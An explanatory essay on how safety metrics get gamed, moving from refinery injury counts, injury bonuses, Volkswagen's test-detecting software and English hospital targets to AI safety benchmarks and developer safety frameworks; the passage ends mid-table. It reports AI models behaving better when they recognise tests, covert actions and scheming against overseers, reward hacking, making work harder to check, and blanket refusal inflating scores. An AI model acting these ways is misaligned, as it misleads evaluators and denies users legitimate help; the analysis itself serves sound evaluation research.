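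We can't learn from a short experiment how common surrogation is among managers who have spent years in a refinery. BP's misplaced confidence looks like surrogation, but managers who preferred not to spend money on maintenance would also have had reason to believe the injury figures. Using several measures isn't always enough. Transocean had two, but both added up incidents across the whole fleet, so they were unlikely to conflict when a single rig was in danger.

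### Bonuses for reporting no injuries

An injury count can become less accurate once workers are paid to keep it low. Suppose an employer pays each member of a 20-person crew $100 if nobody reports an injury all year. A worker who reports a sprained wrist loses her $100 and costs her colleagues a total of $1,900. She may keep quiet for their sake, or because she is afraid of what they will say.

GAO estimated that in 2010, 22 percent of American manufacturers had programmes that rewarded low injury rates. Nearly three quarters of these gave workers rewards for having no reported injuries. Among manufacturers that did contract work, 38 percent of those whose potential customers had asked to see injury rates had such programmes, compared with 13 percent of the others. Customers who wanted safe suppliers may therefore have encouraged them to reward low injury rates. But large manufacturers were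 much more likely than small ones to have these programmes, and customers may simply have asked large suppliers for their rates more often.

Many of the safety experts and officials GAO interviewed gave a plausible explanation of how these rewards could suppress injury reports, but little research had tested it. GAO found six studies of safety incentives published between 2001 and 2011. Only two examined reporting, and neither found an effect. One covered programmes that reward low injury rates, and it asked nurses in two states how often people at their workplace reported injuries. The other covered programmes that reward safe behaviour, such as suggesting improvements. Those programmes give workers less reason to hide an injury. Both studies relied on workers' own accounts, which may be wrong.

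A third study found that rewards for safe behaviour lowered injury rates, while rewards for low injury rates had no effect. This counts against the view that rewards for low rates commonly suppress reports, because suppression should have lowered the recorded rate.

There is better evidence about a related policy, testing workers for drugs after an accident. A study at a large retail chain found signs that this testing discouraged reports of minor injuries that are easy to hide. If a policy makes work safer, serious injuries should fall along with minor ones, but if workers are hiding injuries, reports of sprains should fall while reports of amputations do not. Researchers can rarely check for hidden injuries directly, because they don't have access to the medical records of workers who didn't report them.

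Injury-free bonuses probably suppress some reports, particularly when the injury is minor and reporting it would lose the whole crew the bonus, but by 2012 nobody had measured how many. How employers manage safety in general may matter more. Three of the four studies on this question in GAO's review found that workers reported more injuries where employers encouraged open discussion of safety. A site with a good safety culture could therefore have a higher injury count than one where people are afraid to speak up.

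### Volkswagen's two modes of driving

Volkswagen gamed its emissions test without altering the records. American regulators limit how much nitrogen oxide, a harmful gas, a car may emit, and they measured emissions by running the car through a standard driving cycle on rollers in a laboratory. Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that used signals such as speed, steering and air pressure to detect the test. The software turned the emission controls fully on during the test and reduced them in normal driving, which avoided some of the controls' disadvantages for the driver and the manufacturer.

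The test accurately measured the car's emissions in the laboratory, so repeating it would not have exposed the problem. In 2014 researchers from West Virginia University found the discrepancy by fitting portable instruments to three diesel cars and driving them on ordinary roads. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit and the other 5 to 20 times, although both had met the limit in the laboratory. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit on the road, so a diesel car could meet the standard without cheating.

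In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of breaking the law by using software that turned on full emissions controls only during tests. The company admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software. Few owners could have noticed, since the cars drove well and the pollution mostly affected other people. The regulator made the fraud easier by using a fixed, published test that was easy to tell apart from real driving. Evaluators face a similar difficulty with AI models that behave differently when tested.

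### English ambulances and hospitals

From 2001 the British government gave each local organisation, or *trust*, in England's National Health Service an annual rating of up to three stars. A few key targets, mostly for waiting times, counted heavily towards the rating. The government published the ratings, and managers of low-rated trusts could lose their jobs. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) calls the system "targets and terror" and compares it with Soviet planning.

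Reported performance improved sharply. Since 1996, ambulance services had been expected to reach 75 percent of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, but in 1999–2000 some managed only 40 percent. After the target became important for the star ratings in 2002–03, even the worst reported nearly 70 percent. In hospital emergency departments, the share of patients who stayed longer than four hours fell from 23 percent in 2002 to 5.3 percent in the spring of 2004. By March 2003, almost nobody in England was officially waiting more than a year for planned hospital admission. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, which had no star ratings, reported that 10, 16 and 22 percent of their waiting patients had waited that long.

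Some of the reported improvement in ambulance response times was false. Inspectors found evidence that a third of ambulance trusts had "corrected" their times. If staff record times honestly, the number of responses at each minute should fall fairly smoothly after the peak. The corrected records had a spike at eight minutes and very few responses just after it, which suggests that staff had changed times of between eight and nine minutes to meet the eight-minute target.

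A threshold also affects operational decisions, not just record-keeping. Under an eight-minute target, an ambulance that arrives in three minutes counts the same as one that takes seven, and a 20-minute wait counts no worse than a nine-minute one. Some trusts allegedly moved ambulance depots from the countryside into towns, where they could reach more people in time. This may have helped more patients than it harmed, but people in rural areas had to wait longer, which the percentage of calls reached on time didn't show. Calls classified as life-threatening made up fewer than 10 percent of emergency calls in some trusts and more than 50 percent in others, and the classification rules gave some patients in urgent need a lower priority than less serious cases.

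To meet the four-hour limit, hospitals brought in extra staff and cancelled operations while the government was measuring performance. Some made patients wait in ambulances outside until the emergency department was confident it could deal with them in time, which could leave no ambulance for the next emergency. To meet a separate limit on how long patients could wait on trolleys for a bed, hospitals put the trolleys in hallways and called them beds.

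In the most serious case of harm that Bevan and Hood describe, a large hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which the target didn't cover. The hospital counted its new patients accurately, but incident reports showed that 25 patients lost their sight over two years because of the cancellations and delays, and the true number was probably higher. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts that effort will shift in this way when a reward covers only one of two competing tasks.

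Patient surveys suggest that the gains in emergency departments were partly real. In 2002–03, most trusts officially dealt with 90 percent of patients within four hours, but 69 percent of patients reported being there for less than four hours. Two years later the official figure was 96 percent, and the patients' figure had risen eight points to 77 percent. Patients may misjudge how long they waited or count time spent in an ambulance outside, but they had no bonus or job that depended on their answers.

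Nobody systematically audited the data, even though much of it came from the trusts themselves. Bevan and Hood suspect that the government, like Soviet supervisors before it, preferred not to look. The studies they cite found gaming in 7 to 33 percent of the organisations examined, but much of the evidence was discovered by chance. Their article therefore shows that gaming was a real problem, but not how much of the national improvement was false.

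### Studies that defend the targets

*Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction*, by Kelman and Friedman, gives a much more favorable picture of the four-hour target. Using data from all 155 English hospital trusts, they found very large reductions in waiting times between 2003 and 2006. They also looked for the harmful side effects that critics had predicted and found no evidence of any of them.

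Bad examples might all come from a few badly run hospitals, so a study that covers every trust is a useful check on them. It should also be able to detect large side effects that show up in routine statistics. It is less suited to finding harm that nobody recorded, or a trick that moved patients across the threshold by a few minutes. What happened to the 25 eye patients was serious, but so few cases would be hard to see in national figures.

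*Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (Propper, Sutton, Whitnall and colleagues, 2010) examined waiting-time targets for planned treatment by comparing England with Scotland, which had a similar health service but didn't adopt the English regime of published targets and threats to managers. Better medicine, or any other change common to both countries, should have shortened waits in Scotland too. The English policy reduced waiting times relative to Scotland, and the researchers found no sign that hospitals had neglected less closely monitored work or that patients left hospital in worse health.

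This comparison addresses an important weakness in a simple before-and-after count, but it assumes that nothing else affected the two countries differently over the same period. Its checks on activity and patients' health would catch widespread neglect, but might miss a practice confined to one department or harm that appeared only years later. *You Don’t Always Get What You Want*, a summary from the Office of Health Economics, a British research organisation, describes less favourable evidence from 161 English trusts. Shorter average waits went with higher readmission rates, so hospitals may have discharged patients too soon. This is only an association, though, and trusts with short waits may also have had different kinds of patients.

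*Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, a 2018 working paper by Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, provides the most detailed evidence, using records of individual emergency visits from 2011 to 2013. By then, a hospital that missed the overall target in a given week was fined about $300 for each late patient, more than twice the average payment for treating a patient. Gruber, Hoe and Stoye found a very large spike in departures at the four-hour limit.

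Researchers used the spike in patients leaving just before the four-hour limit to estimate how the target affected patients. Without a target, the number leaving should change smoothly from minute to minute, so the excess just before four hours consists of people who would otherwise have left later. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 300 patients leave in the last ten minutes before the limit, when 100 would be expected without a target. If 2 percent of those 100 would normally die within a month, and 3 percent of the other 200 would have died had they left later, the death rate for the whole group should be about 2.7 percent. If the actual rate is lower, something about the target seems to have helped.

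Using this method, Gruber and colleagues estimated that the target shortened affected patients' waits by 19 minutes, or 8 percent, and reduced their deaths within 30 days by 14 percent and within a year by 3 percent. They also found that doctors ordered more tests and admitted more patients to hospital wards. The additional admissions used so few resources that many seem to have been made to end the recorded wait. Government payments for inpatient care rose by about 5 percent as a result.

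Either the shorter waits or the extra admissions could have saved the lives. To separate the two effects, the researchers first compared patients with more and less severe conditions. The target shortened these groups' waits by different amounts but had a similar effect on their admissions. They then compared times when the wards were more and less crowded. The target's effect on admissions differed between these times, but its effect on waits was about the same. The reduction in deaths varied with severity and hardly at all with crowding, so the shorter waits were probably responsible.

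A 14 percent fall in deaths is large for a 19-minute reduction in waits. The estimate assumes that staff didn't selectively rush healthier patients through before the limit. The researchers found no difference in observable patient characteristics, but doctors see things that don't appear in the data. Waits weren't systematically recorded before the target, so the paper can't measure the effect of introducing it, including the effect of the new computer systems that hospitals bought to track patients. Still, falsifying recorded times wouldn't prevent deaths, so if the estimate is even roughly right, much of the improvement in waits was real.

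Kelman and Friedman found no gaming, but Gruber and colleagues' results suggest that this doesn't rule it out. In patient records from a later period, Gruber and colleagues found a distortion with no medical benefit, along with a change that apparently saved lives. Bevan and Hood had good reason to complain about the figures, but the government may still have been right to set a target.

### When targets improved the outcome

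The English waiting-time targets had a big advantage over the injury rates used at BP and Transocean. Long waits in an emergency department are harmful in themselves, so a hospital that actually shortened them helped patients. Preventing falls at a refinery also helped people, but it did little to prevent explosions.

The hospitals also started from a bad position, with 23 percent of patients spending more than four hours in the emergency department, so they could probably speed up care without sacrificing anything more valuable. Propper and colleagues suggest that targets may work where people widely agree that performance needs to improve, and Neth's model implies that a crude target helps most where the starting point is poor. Such a target may become less useful as it succeeds, because the easy improvements run out and the remaining ways to raise the score are more likely to involve follow-up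 appointments or hallway beds.

Real improvement also has to be feasible. An emergency department could shorten waits by bringing in more staff or sending for test results earlier. A Soviet official who had promised an impossible amount of meat could only lie or slaughter animals meant for the next year.

Finally, somebody needs to check the result against a measure the agent doesn't control. Gruber and colleagues could do this with official death records because English emergency departments treated more than 9 million people a year. BP could not have used a similar comparison to find out whether a lower injury rate meant a safer plant, because it had only five American refineries and major explosions were very rare.

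## How an AI safety score can rise without safer systems

Evaluators of AI models have nothing comparable to the English death records. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 40 tests of models that act through tools such as email and code, and found that nobody had validated the results against records of real incidents. Outsiders therefore rely heavily on the scores, which can rise for reasons that have little to do with safety.

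### From test items to a score

A safety benchmark combines a fixed set of test items with a rule for scoring the answers. The evaluator gives the model each item, scores its answer, and averages the scores. A program can check multiple-choice answers against a key, but evaluators often use a second language model to grade open-ended answers.

AgentHarm, for example, tests whether a tool-using model will carry out harmful tasks, such as fraud. Each task has a list of criteria, and the model's harm score is the share of criteria it meets, averaged across tasks. Subtracting this from 1 gives a safety score. If there were only two tasks, a model that met three of five criteria on one and refused the other would have a harm score of 0.3 and a safety score of 0.7. A model that tried to do both but failed at every step would get the maximum safety score of 1.

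A model can score well on safety because it is too incompetent to complete harmful tasks. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 models on AgentHarm, and the highest safety score, 0.89, went to Llama-3.1-8B, one of the weakest on a test of scientific knowledge. It may have refused more often than the others or been less able to complete the harmful tasks, and the score doesn't distinguish between the two. The paper introducing WASP, another benchmark, calls the second possibility "security by incompetence".

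Developers publish safety scores when they release a model, customers use them to choose between models, and researchers use them to judge whether a safety technique works. In each case the score is a proxy for how the model will behave with real users and tools.

### Larger models and better scores

A developer can raise many safety scores just by training a more capable model. Ren, Basart and colleagues identified which ones in *Safetywashing* (2024). They took 26 chat models' scores on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics and medicine, and converted them to a common scale. Each model's capability score was the weighted combination of these results that varied most between models, known as the first principal component. It accounted for about 71 percent of the variation.

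They then compared the models' ranking by capability with their ranking on each safety benchmark. The rank correlation is 100 percent if the two rankings are identical, zero if they are unrelated, and −100 percent if one is the reverse of the other.

| Benchmark | Behaviour that earns a high score | Correlation with capability (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2 |
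| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people tend to prefer | 78.7 |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to defeat safeguards | −31.4 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving ethically in text adventure games | −49.9 |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the answer the user prefers | −66.8 |

Pairs of capability benchmarks correlated at 67.5 percent on average, so the top three safety benchmarks tracked capability at least as closely as a typical capability benchmark did. Ren and colleagues found that around half of the safety benchmarks were closely connected to capability. They use *safetywashing* to mean presenting such capability gains as advances in safety.

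An improvement can still be valuable when the correlation is high. A model that repeats fewer misconceptions is better for its users, even if it improved only because it was bigger. But the developer would have got that improvement without any safety research. The table also suggests that knowing what is right differs from doing it, because more capable models were better at recognising moral considerations but more likely to flatter the user.

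The choice of formula can also turn a safety measure into a capability measure. A model is well calibrated if it's right 70 percent of the time when it says it's 70 percent sure. Evaluators often measure this with the Brier score, for which lower is better. In a simple version with right or wrong answers, it is the sum of two terms, the squared calibration error and a term that shrinks as the model becomes more accurate:

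- A model that is right 60 percent of the time and always says 60 percent has no calibration error, but its Brier score is 0 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24.
- A model that is right 95 percent of the time and always claims to be certain is overconfident, but its Brier score is 0.05² + 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.05.

The overconfident model gets a much better score. Across the language models Ren and colleagues examined, the Brier score had a 95.5 percent correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1 percent for calibration error alone.

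### What later tests of the benchmarks found

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) repeated this kind of analysis with 53 models and 56 benchmarks, 39 of them for safety. It also examined whether tests meant to measure the same thing correlate with each other. Capability tests mostly did, but for tests of refusal, bias and the ability to detect unsafe content, the correlation was frequently close to zero or negative.

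Scores can rise without safer systems partly because of how evaluators grade the answers. One study compared tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, and found that a shared scoring format predicted similar model rankings about twice as strongly as a shared subject did. Tests graded by a language model tended to rank models similarly, whatever the tests were supposed to measure. A developer might therefore raise several unrelated scores at once by training its model to write in the style these graders score highly, though the study didn't test this.

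Desai and colleagues also found that BBQ, a popular bias test, seems to measure reasoning rather than bias. BBQ describes an ambiguous situation, such as a man and a woman who both go to the gym, and asks which of them is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. A model may choose the man because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly, so better reasoning raises the score even if the prejudice remains. Models' rankings on BBQ accuracy were closer to their rankings on reasoning tests than to their rankings on other bias tests. BBQ is often the only bias score that companies report for a new commercial model.

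These results complicate the original warning from Ren and colleagues, who were mainly worried about safety scores that follow capability. A score that doesn't follow capability may not measure the advertised kind of safety either. Desai and colleagues don't call the weakly correlated tests badly made, because bias or harm may include several things that don't rise and fall together. Their main findings held for models released both before and after October 2024, so they aren't limited to older models.

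The number of models tested also matters. When Wang and colleagues had tested nine models, the correlation between one of their safety measures and a widely used knowledge test was 0.85, where 1 means both rank the models in the same order. With 20 models, it was 0.16. Researchers who tested only a few models could easily have concluded that the safety measure tracked knowledge when it mostly didn't.

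### A high score for calling everything unsafe

In R-Judge, a model labels each of 571 records of what tool-using models did as safe or unsafe. The main score, F1, combines *precision*, the share of the model's "unsafe" labels that are correct, and *recall*, the share of unsafe records that it labels unsafe. F1 is twice their product divided by their sum.

A program that labels every record "unsafe" without reading it catches every unsafe record, so its recall is 1. Since 52.7 percent of the records are unsafe, its precision is 0.527, and its F1 is 2 × 0.527 / 1.527, or 0.690. Wang and colleagues found that this score beats five of 21 real models, all of which could tell safe from unsafe to some extent. The model o3-mini correctly labeled 97 percent of the harmless records safe but scored only 0.702, because it missed more of the unsafe ones. If 90 percent of the records had been unsafe,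 the program that always answers "unsafe" would have scored 0.947.

The flaw is easy to fix by using *balanced accuracy*, which averages the share of unsafe records and the share of harmless records that a model labels correctly. The program that always answers "unsafe" scores 0.5, the same as random guessing, while o3-mini scores 0.76.

Tests of a model's own behaviour can have the same weakness. If a test counts only harmful actions, a model can get a perfect score by refusing every request, including harmless ones such as booking a dentist appointment. Of the 40 benchmarks in Li and colleagues' review, 24 reported only safety. Another 12 reported safety and usefulness separately, three combined them, and one measured excessive refusal.

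Desai and colleagues found that models that were better at refusing harmful requests tended to be worse at answering harmless ones that looked suspicious. Part of a good refusal score may therefore reflect general caution instead of an ability to recognise harm. A developer is unlikely to sell a model that refuses everything, because customers would leave, but it could sell one that is somewhat too cautious. If the published score covered only harmful requests, the extra caution would look like progress.

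### Choosing which test to report

Wang and colleagues initially thought they had found a similar trade-off in tool-using models. Among the first seven models they tested, those that avoided harmful tasks on AgentHarm tended to be worse at recognizing harmless records on R-Judge (a correlation of −0.64). With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When the researchers drew seven models at random from the 18, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of 0.5 or stronger, positive or negative, so the apparent trade-off was probably an accident of which models they tested first. The figure for 18 models isn't very stable either, because leaving out a single developer's models could move it anywhere from −0.22 to +0.39.

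The same 18 models ranked very differently on the three tests they all completed. Higher numbers mean safer results in each column below. InjecAgent tests whether a model follows instructions that an attacker has hidden in something it reads.

| Model | Clears harmless records (R-Judge) | Resists hidden instructions (InjecAgent) | Avoids harmful tasks (AgentHarm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.89 |
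| o3-mini | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.42 |
| Mistral-Large | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.24 |

Llama-3.1-8B ranked first of the 18 models on AgentHarm but last at clearing harmless records. GPT-4.1-nano ranked first on InjecAgent. Each model in the top three rows could be advertised as the safest tested using only accurate numbers.

Li and colleagues had already found a similar disagreement with newer models and four benchmarks, two of which test resistance to hidden instructions. GPT-5.4 carried out very few harmful tasks on AgentHarm, with a harm score of 0.04, but on AgentDojo the hidden instructions succeeded every time. Grok 4.20 was the worst model on AgentHarm, at 0.74, and the best on AgentDojo, at 0.40. The four rankings scored 0.10 on a measure of agreement that equals 1 when all the rankings are identical. Four random rankings would average 0.25, so there was no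 sign of agreement. This probably exaggerates the conflict somewhat, because ten of the 12 models tied at zero on InjecAgent, so that test barely distinguished between them.

If 12 models take four unrelated tests, each model has a one-in-four chance of finishing in the top three on any one test, and a 68 percent chance (1 − 0.75⁴) of doing so at least once. A developer that reports only its best result can therefore usually claim a top-three finish without changing its model.

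The tests can still be useful, but they measure different things. A model that refuses to commit fraud may still be easy to trick. Wang and colleagues found that scores on AgentHarm agreed well with scores on a separate test of harmful requests, with a correlation of 0.72 after adjusting for differences in the models' knowledge. Tests with a similar purpose can support a narrow claim, such as that a model resists a certain kind of attack. They become misleading when a company or customer treats one of them as a measure of safety in general.

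### Testing many versions and publishing one

A developer can also try several versions of a model on the same test and publish only the highest score. The best evidence comes from Chatbot Arena, a website that scores models by having users compare two anonymous models' answers and vote for the better one. Chatbot Arena mainly ranks capability, but the same thing can happen with a safety test if developers see their results before deciding which to publish.

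*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Chatbot Arena let some companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the one they chose. Meta had 27 private versions on the site in the month before it released Llama 4, and another 16 on a related leaderboard for images. Google had ten, and academic laboratories had none. Apparently not everyone knew that private testing was possible.

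Choosing the best of many noisy scores inflates the result even if all the versions are equally good. This is the regressional failure that Manheim and Garrabrant describe. Singh and colleagues demonstrated it by submitting two identical copies of a model to a leaderboard under different names. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. They then submitted two slightly different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

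The margins of error on the identical copies were about 20 points either way, which implies a typical random error of about 10 points. The best of 27 identical copies would then score about 20 points too high on average. Real versions also differ in quality, so choosing among them can find a model that users actually prefer. Singh and colleagues also simulated the total gain, but the paper gives inconsistent figures (about 100 points from ten versions in one place, and about 50 points from 20 in another), so the live experiment is better evidence.

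Private testing also benefits the developer by providing more of the questions that users ask. In another experiment, the researchers trained models with different amounts of Chatbot Arena data. Increasing that data's share of the training mix from zero to 70 percent raised the model's win rate on a similar test from 23.5 to 49.9 percent, but did little for other tasks. This is close to training the model for the test, although it did get better at something the site's users wanted.

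The lead researchers work at Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticise, and they disclose this in the paper. They also could not see the scores of Meta's private versions, so they don't know how many points Meta gained. But Meta said in its announcement of Llama 4 that the version with the high Chatbot Arena score was experimental and optimised for conversation. Meta released a different version for the public to download.

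### When the model recognises the test

Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to recognise emissions tests, but a language model may learn to recognise safety tests without anybody intending it, because test scenarios often share features, such as a suspiciously easy opportunity to misbehave. Researchers call this ability *evaluation awareness*.

A model's ability to recognise tests can have a large effect on its safety score. A model might misbehave in 1 percent of cases when it recognises a test and in 10 percent when it doesn't. If it recognises 80 percent of tests, evaluators will measure misbehaviour in 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 10, or 2.8 percent of cases. If a new version recognises 95 percent of tests and is otherwise unchanged, the measured rate falls to about 1.5 percent. The developer would report that it had nearly halved misbehaviour, but users would still face misbehaviour in 10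 percent of cases.

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, published a study of training meant to stop models from acting covertly, for instance by lying about what they had done. The training cut the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. But models often mentioned, in the reasoning they write out before answering, that they might be in a test. Covert actions became rarer when the researchers made models more aware of being tested, and more common when they made them less aware. The researchers therefore could not rule out that some of the improvement came from models recognising the test.

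The same month, Anthropic reported a related experiment in the system card (safety report) for its Claude Sonnet 4.5 model. Its researchers suppressed patterns inside the model that were associated with recognising a test, and misbehaviour increased in some cases. This experiment is useful because it doesn't depend on what the model writes. A model may recognise a test without mentioning it, so counting mentions gives only a rough idea of how often models recognise tests. Both studies describe models from 2025, and neither gives a rate that we can assume holds for later models.

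Most current tests of tool-using models don't look much like real use. In Li and colleagues' review, 34 of the 40 benchmarks ran in simplified artificial environments and only one in a live environment. Small details of a test can also change the result. In one study they describe, removing a single tool cut the rate at which models schemed against their overseers from 59 percent to 3 percent. This sensitivity makes it hard to predict from a test how a model will behave elsewhere, though it isn't necessarily a sign of evaluation awareness.

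### Reward hacking as an equilibrium

So far the reasons for a misleading score have mostly been practical ones. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* argues that some distortion is unavoidable, however good the evaluators are. *Reward hacking* is the usual name in AI research for a model raising its measured score without doing what its developer wanted. The paper adapts Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory of competing tasks, and its basic result rests on four assumptions:

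- The quality of a model's work has at least two dimensions, such as accuracy and tact.
- The evaluation covers only some of them.
- Training makes the model respond to the evaluation.
- The model has a limited amount of effort to divide, which in practice means computation.

The model in the paper acts as if it gives each dimension a weight of λr + (1 − λ)w if the evaluation covers it, and only (1 − λ)w if the evaluation misses it. Here w is how much the developer cares about the dimension, r is how strongly the evaluation rewards it, and λ, between 0 and 1, is the extent to which the model's behaviour is driven by the evaluation instead of goals it shares with the developer.

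In one example, the developer values two dimensions equally (w = 1 for both), but the evaluation covers only one of them (r = 1). The model has 100 units of effort to divide between the two, and quality in each dimension is the square root of the effort spent on it. The best division is then proportional to the squares of the dimensions' weights.

| λ | Effort on the measured dimension | Effort on the unmeasured dimension | Measured quality | Total quality |
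|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 7.07 | 14.14 |
| 0.5 | 80 | 20 | 8.94 | 13.42 |
| 0.9 | 99 | 1 | 9.95 | 10.95 |

As λ rises from 0 to 0.9, measured quality increases by 41 percent and total quality falls by 23 percent. The paper proves that, under its assumptions, the unmeasured dimensions never get more effort than the developer would want, and total quality is below the best possible level. Developers can often inspect the formula used to train their model in advance for dimensions that it rewards too much or too little. For example, if human raters prefer pleasing answers to correct ones, the developer should expect the model to flatter.

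A second result, about tools, also assumes that quality depends on how tools work together as well as on each tool separately. If every pair matters, ten tools have 10 + 45 = 55 dimensions of quality, and 100 tools have 100 + 4,950 = 5,050. An evaluation team that can run five checks per tool covers 91 percent of the dimensions with ten tools and about 10 percent with 100. The paper proves that coverage falls toward zero as tools are added, unless the evaluation budget grows roughly with the square of the number of tools.

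The paper's proof doesn't establish its further conclusion that reward hacking must get worse without limit. The proof assumes that distortion always rises with the share of quality that nobody measures, which the earlier result doesn't show. In the example above, if the evaluation covered neither dimension, both would have the same weight, 1 − λ, and the model would again divide its effort equally. Holmstrom and Milgrom's builder behaves the same way under a fixed wage. Measuring nothing removes the distortion here, but only because the setup assumes that the model partly shares the developer's goals and spends all its effort regardless of what is measured.

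The paper also considers models that interfere with the evaluation itself, for example by producing work too long or complicated for evaluators to judge properly. It conjectures that a weak model does better by putting all its effort into the work, but that above some level of capability a model gains more by making the work harder to check. More capable models could then leave the developer worse off. The paper calls this the Campbell regime, after Donald Campbell's warning that indicators under pressure become corrupt. It gives only a partial argument that such a threshold exists, and no experiments.

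Evaluation awareness also makes it harder to estimate λ, the paper's central number. The paper proposes comparing a model's behavior with and without evaluation, but the comparison will give the wrong answer if the model can't distinguish the two situations or mistakes one for the other.

### Poor measurement and deliberate gaming

A misleading score doesn't show that a developer meant to mislead anyone. BBQ accuracy would rise with better reasoning even if every company were honest, and a researcher who uses F1 may not know that a constant answer scores so well. Ren and colleagues say that companies use safetywashing for public relations, especially when under public pressure or regulatory scrutiny, but they don't document anyone's motives. They do show that Google DeepMind reported a version of BBQ as a safety measure although the test's creators had included it only for comparison, but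 a misunderstanding would explain this as well as an intent to mislead would.

Chatbot Arena is the clearest case of deliberate effort to raise a score, because Meta chose to submit 27 versions of a model and to tune one for conversation. But the site allowed private testing, and companies have ordinary reasons to try several candidates before a release. The evidence shows that Meta tried to do well on the leaderboard, but not that it meant to deceive people about the model they would get. None of these studies reports anything like Volkswagen's admission that it had installed software to detect emissions tests.

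For *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five developers of safety benchmarks between November 2025 and January 2026. One thought that companies often publish safety benchmarks as part of a public relations campaign, though his impression doesn't prove their intent. Another worried that the scores give model developers a false sense of safety.

The interviewees who worked in industry said that their own safety evaluations relied on attempts to break the model, usage records, and user complaints rather than published benchmarks, and that they kept revising these methods. If that is common, published scores are mostly for outsiders, while the evidence that companies act on stays private.

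Only one of the five creators regularly updated his benchmark. He assumed that any published question would soon end up in companies' training data, so he estimated an expiry date for each set. The others had neither updated theirs nor planned to, partly because of the cost and partly because they didn't know whether anybody was using them. Five people recruited through the researchers' contacts and social media are too small and selective a sample to show how common this is. But their cases show that the people who maintain a proxy may also have weak incentives, since they get little reward for keeping it accurate.

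### Grading the companies

Public scorecards grade the whole company to avoid relying on a single test. The best known is the AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI. For the December 2025 edition, independent experts graded eight companies on 35 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, governance and current harms. They used public documents and the companies' answers to a questionnaire. The highest overall grade was a C+.

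A company can raise such a grade by making its models safer, but also by answering the questionnaire, publishing a whistleblower policy, or describing tests it already runs. These steps cost much less than developing a new safety technique. Suppose a scorecard gives equal weight to six areas, each marked out of four, and a company has a 2 in every area. If it hires a good writer and gets a 4 for its published documents, its average rises from 2 to 2.33. A large reduction in the harm its models do would raise the average by the same amount if it moved one area from 2 to 4.

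Disclosure has value beyond raising a score. A whistleblower policy that employees can read is more useful than a secret one, and a published description of a test lets outsiders find its faults. Expert graders can also mark down a document that promises nothing, which an automatic formula can't do. But they mostly see what the companies choose to show them, so a company that quietly does good work may get a lower grade than one that writes about mediocre work at length.

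Some of the index's indicators are scores on published safety benchmarks, so the weaknesses of those tests carry over into the grade. Other indicators concern a company's safety framework, its published policy on what safeguards it will apply as its models become more dangerous. The company writes that policy and usually judges whether it has complied.

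## When AI developers set and judge their own safety thresholds

One such safety framework, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), covers three abilities that could help cause severe harm: making biological or chemical weapons, attacking computer systems, and speeding up AI research. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Other companies have similar policies. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, compares them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and lists features they share, including conditions for halting development and an intention to update the policy.

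### From a threshold to a safeguard

OpenAI first describes each threshold in words. In cybersecurity, a model reaches the *High* threshold if, for example, it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches *Critical* if, among other things, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help.

Staff then test the model before release. Each automated test has a preset score at which the model may have reached a threshold. OpenAI describes what these tests measure as proxies. If the company wants more evidence, it can follow up with slower studies, such as laboratory experiments or attempts by outside experts.

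The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, which judges whether the model has crossed the threshold. The group considers the pass marks but isn't bound by them, because it uses "holistic judgment" of all the evidence. It then makes a recommendation to the company's top management, who can accept or reject it, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

The required safeguards depend on that judgement. A model rated High needs adequate protection before release, such as monitoring for misuse or limits on who can use it. A model rated Critical also needs protection during development, and OpenAI must halt development until it has specified what would be adequate. OpenAI therefore describes the danger, tests for it, interprets the results and decides how much protection is enough.

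### Little reason to test harder

A developer wants a high score on a safety benchmark, but it gains from a low score on a test of dangerous capabilities, because it can then release the model without further safeguards. A low score is also easy to get. A model may fail to break into a server because it can't, or because the testers gave it poor tools or too little time, or tested a version trained to refuse. Researchers use the term *elicitation* for bringing out a model's full capabilities.

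Under OpenAI's framework, testers are supposed to use the strongest settings, the best available supporting software, and a version of the model that rarely refuses. OpenAI also treats every result as a lower bound on the model's capabilities, since someone may later find a better way to use it. But if the automated test results stay below their thresholds, the advisory group may recommend no further action.

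Even an honest developer can have an incentive to stop after a quick test. In a hypothetical example, a new model has a 30 percent chance of having a dangerous capability. If it does, a quick test finds the capability 50 percent of the time and a thorough test finds it 90 percent of the time. Neither test gives false alarms. Finding the capability leads to a delay that costs the developer $100 million and removes the danger. Missing it leaves a 5 percent chance of an accident that does $10 billion of damage.

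| | Quick test | Thorough test |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of finding the capability | 15% | 27% |
| Expected cost of delay | $15 million | $27 million |
| Chance of missing the capability | 15% | 3% |
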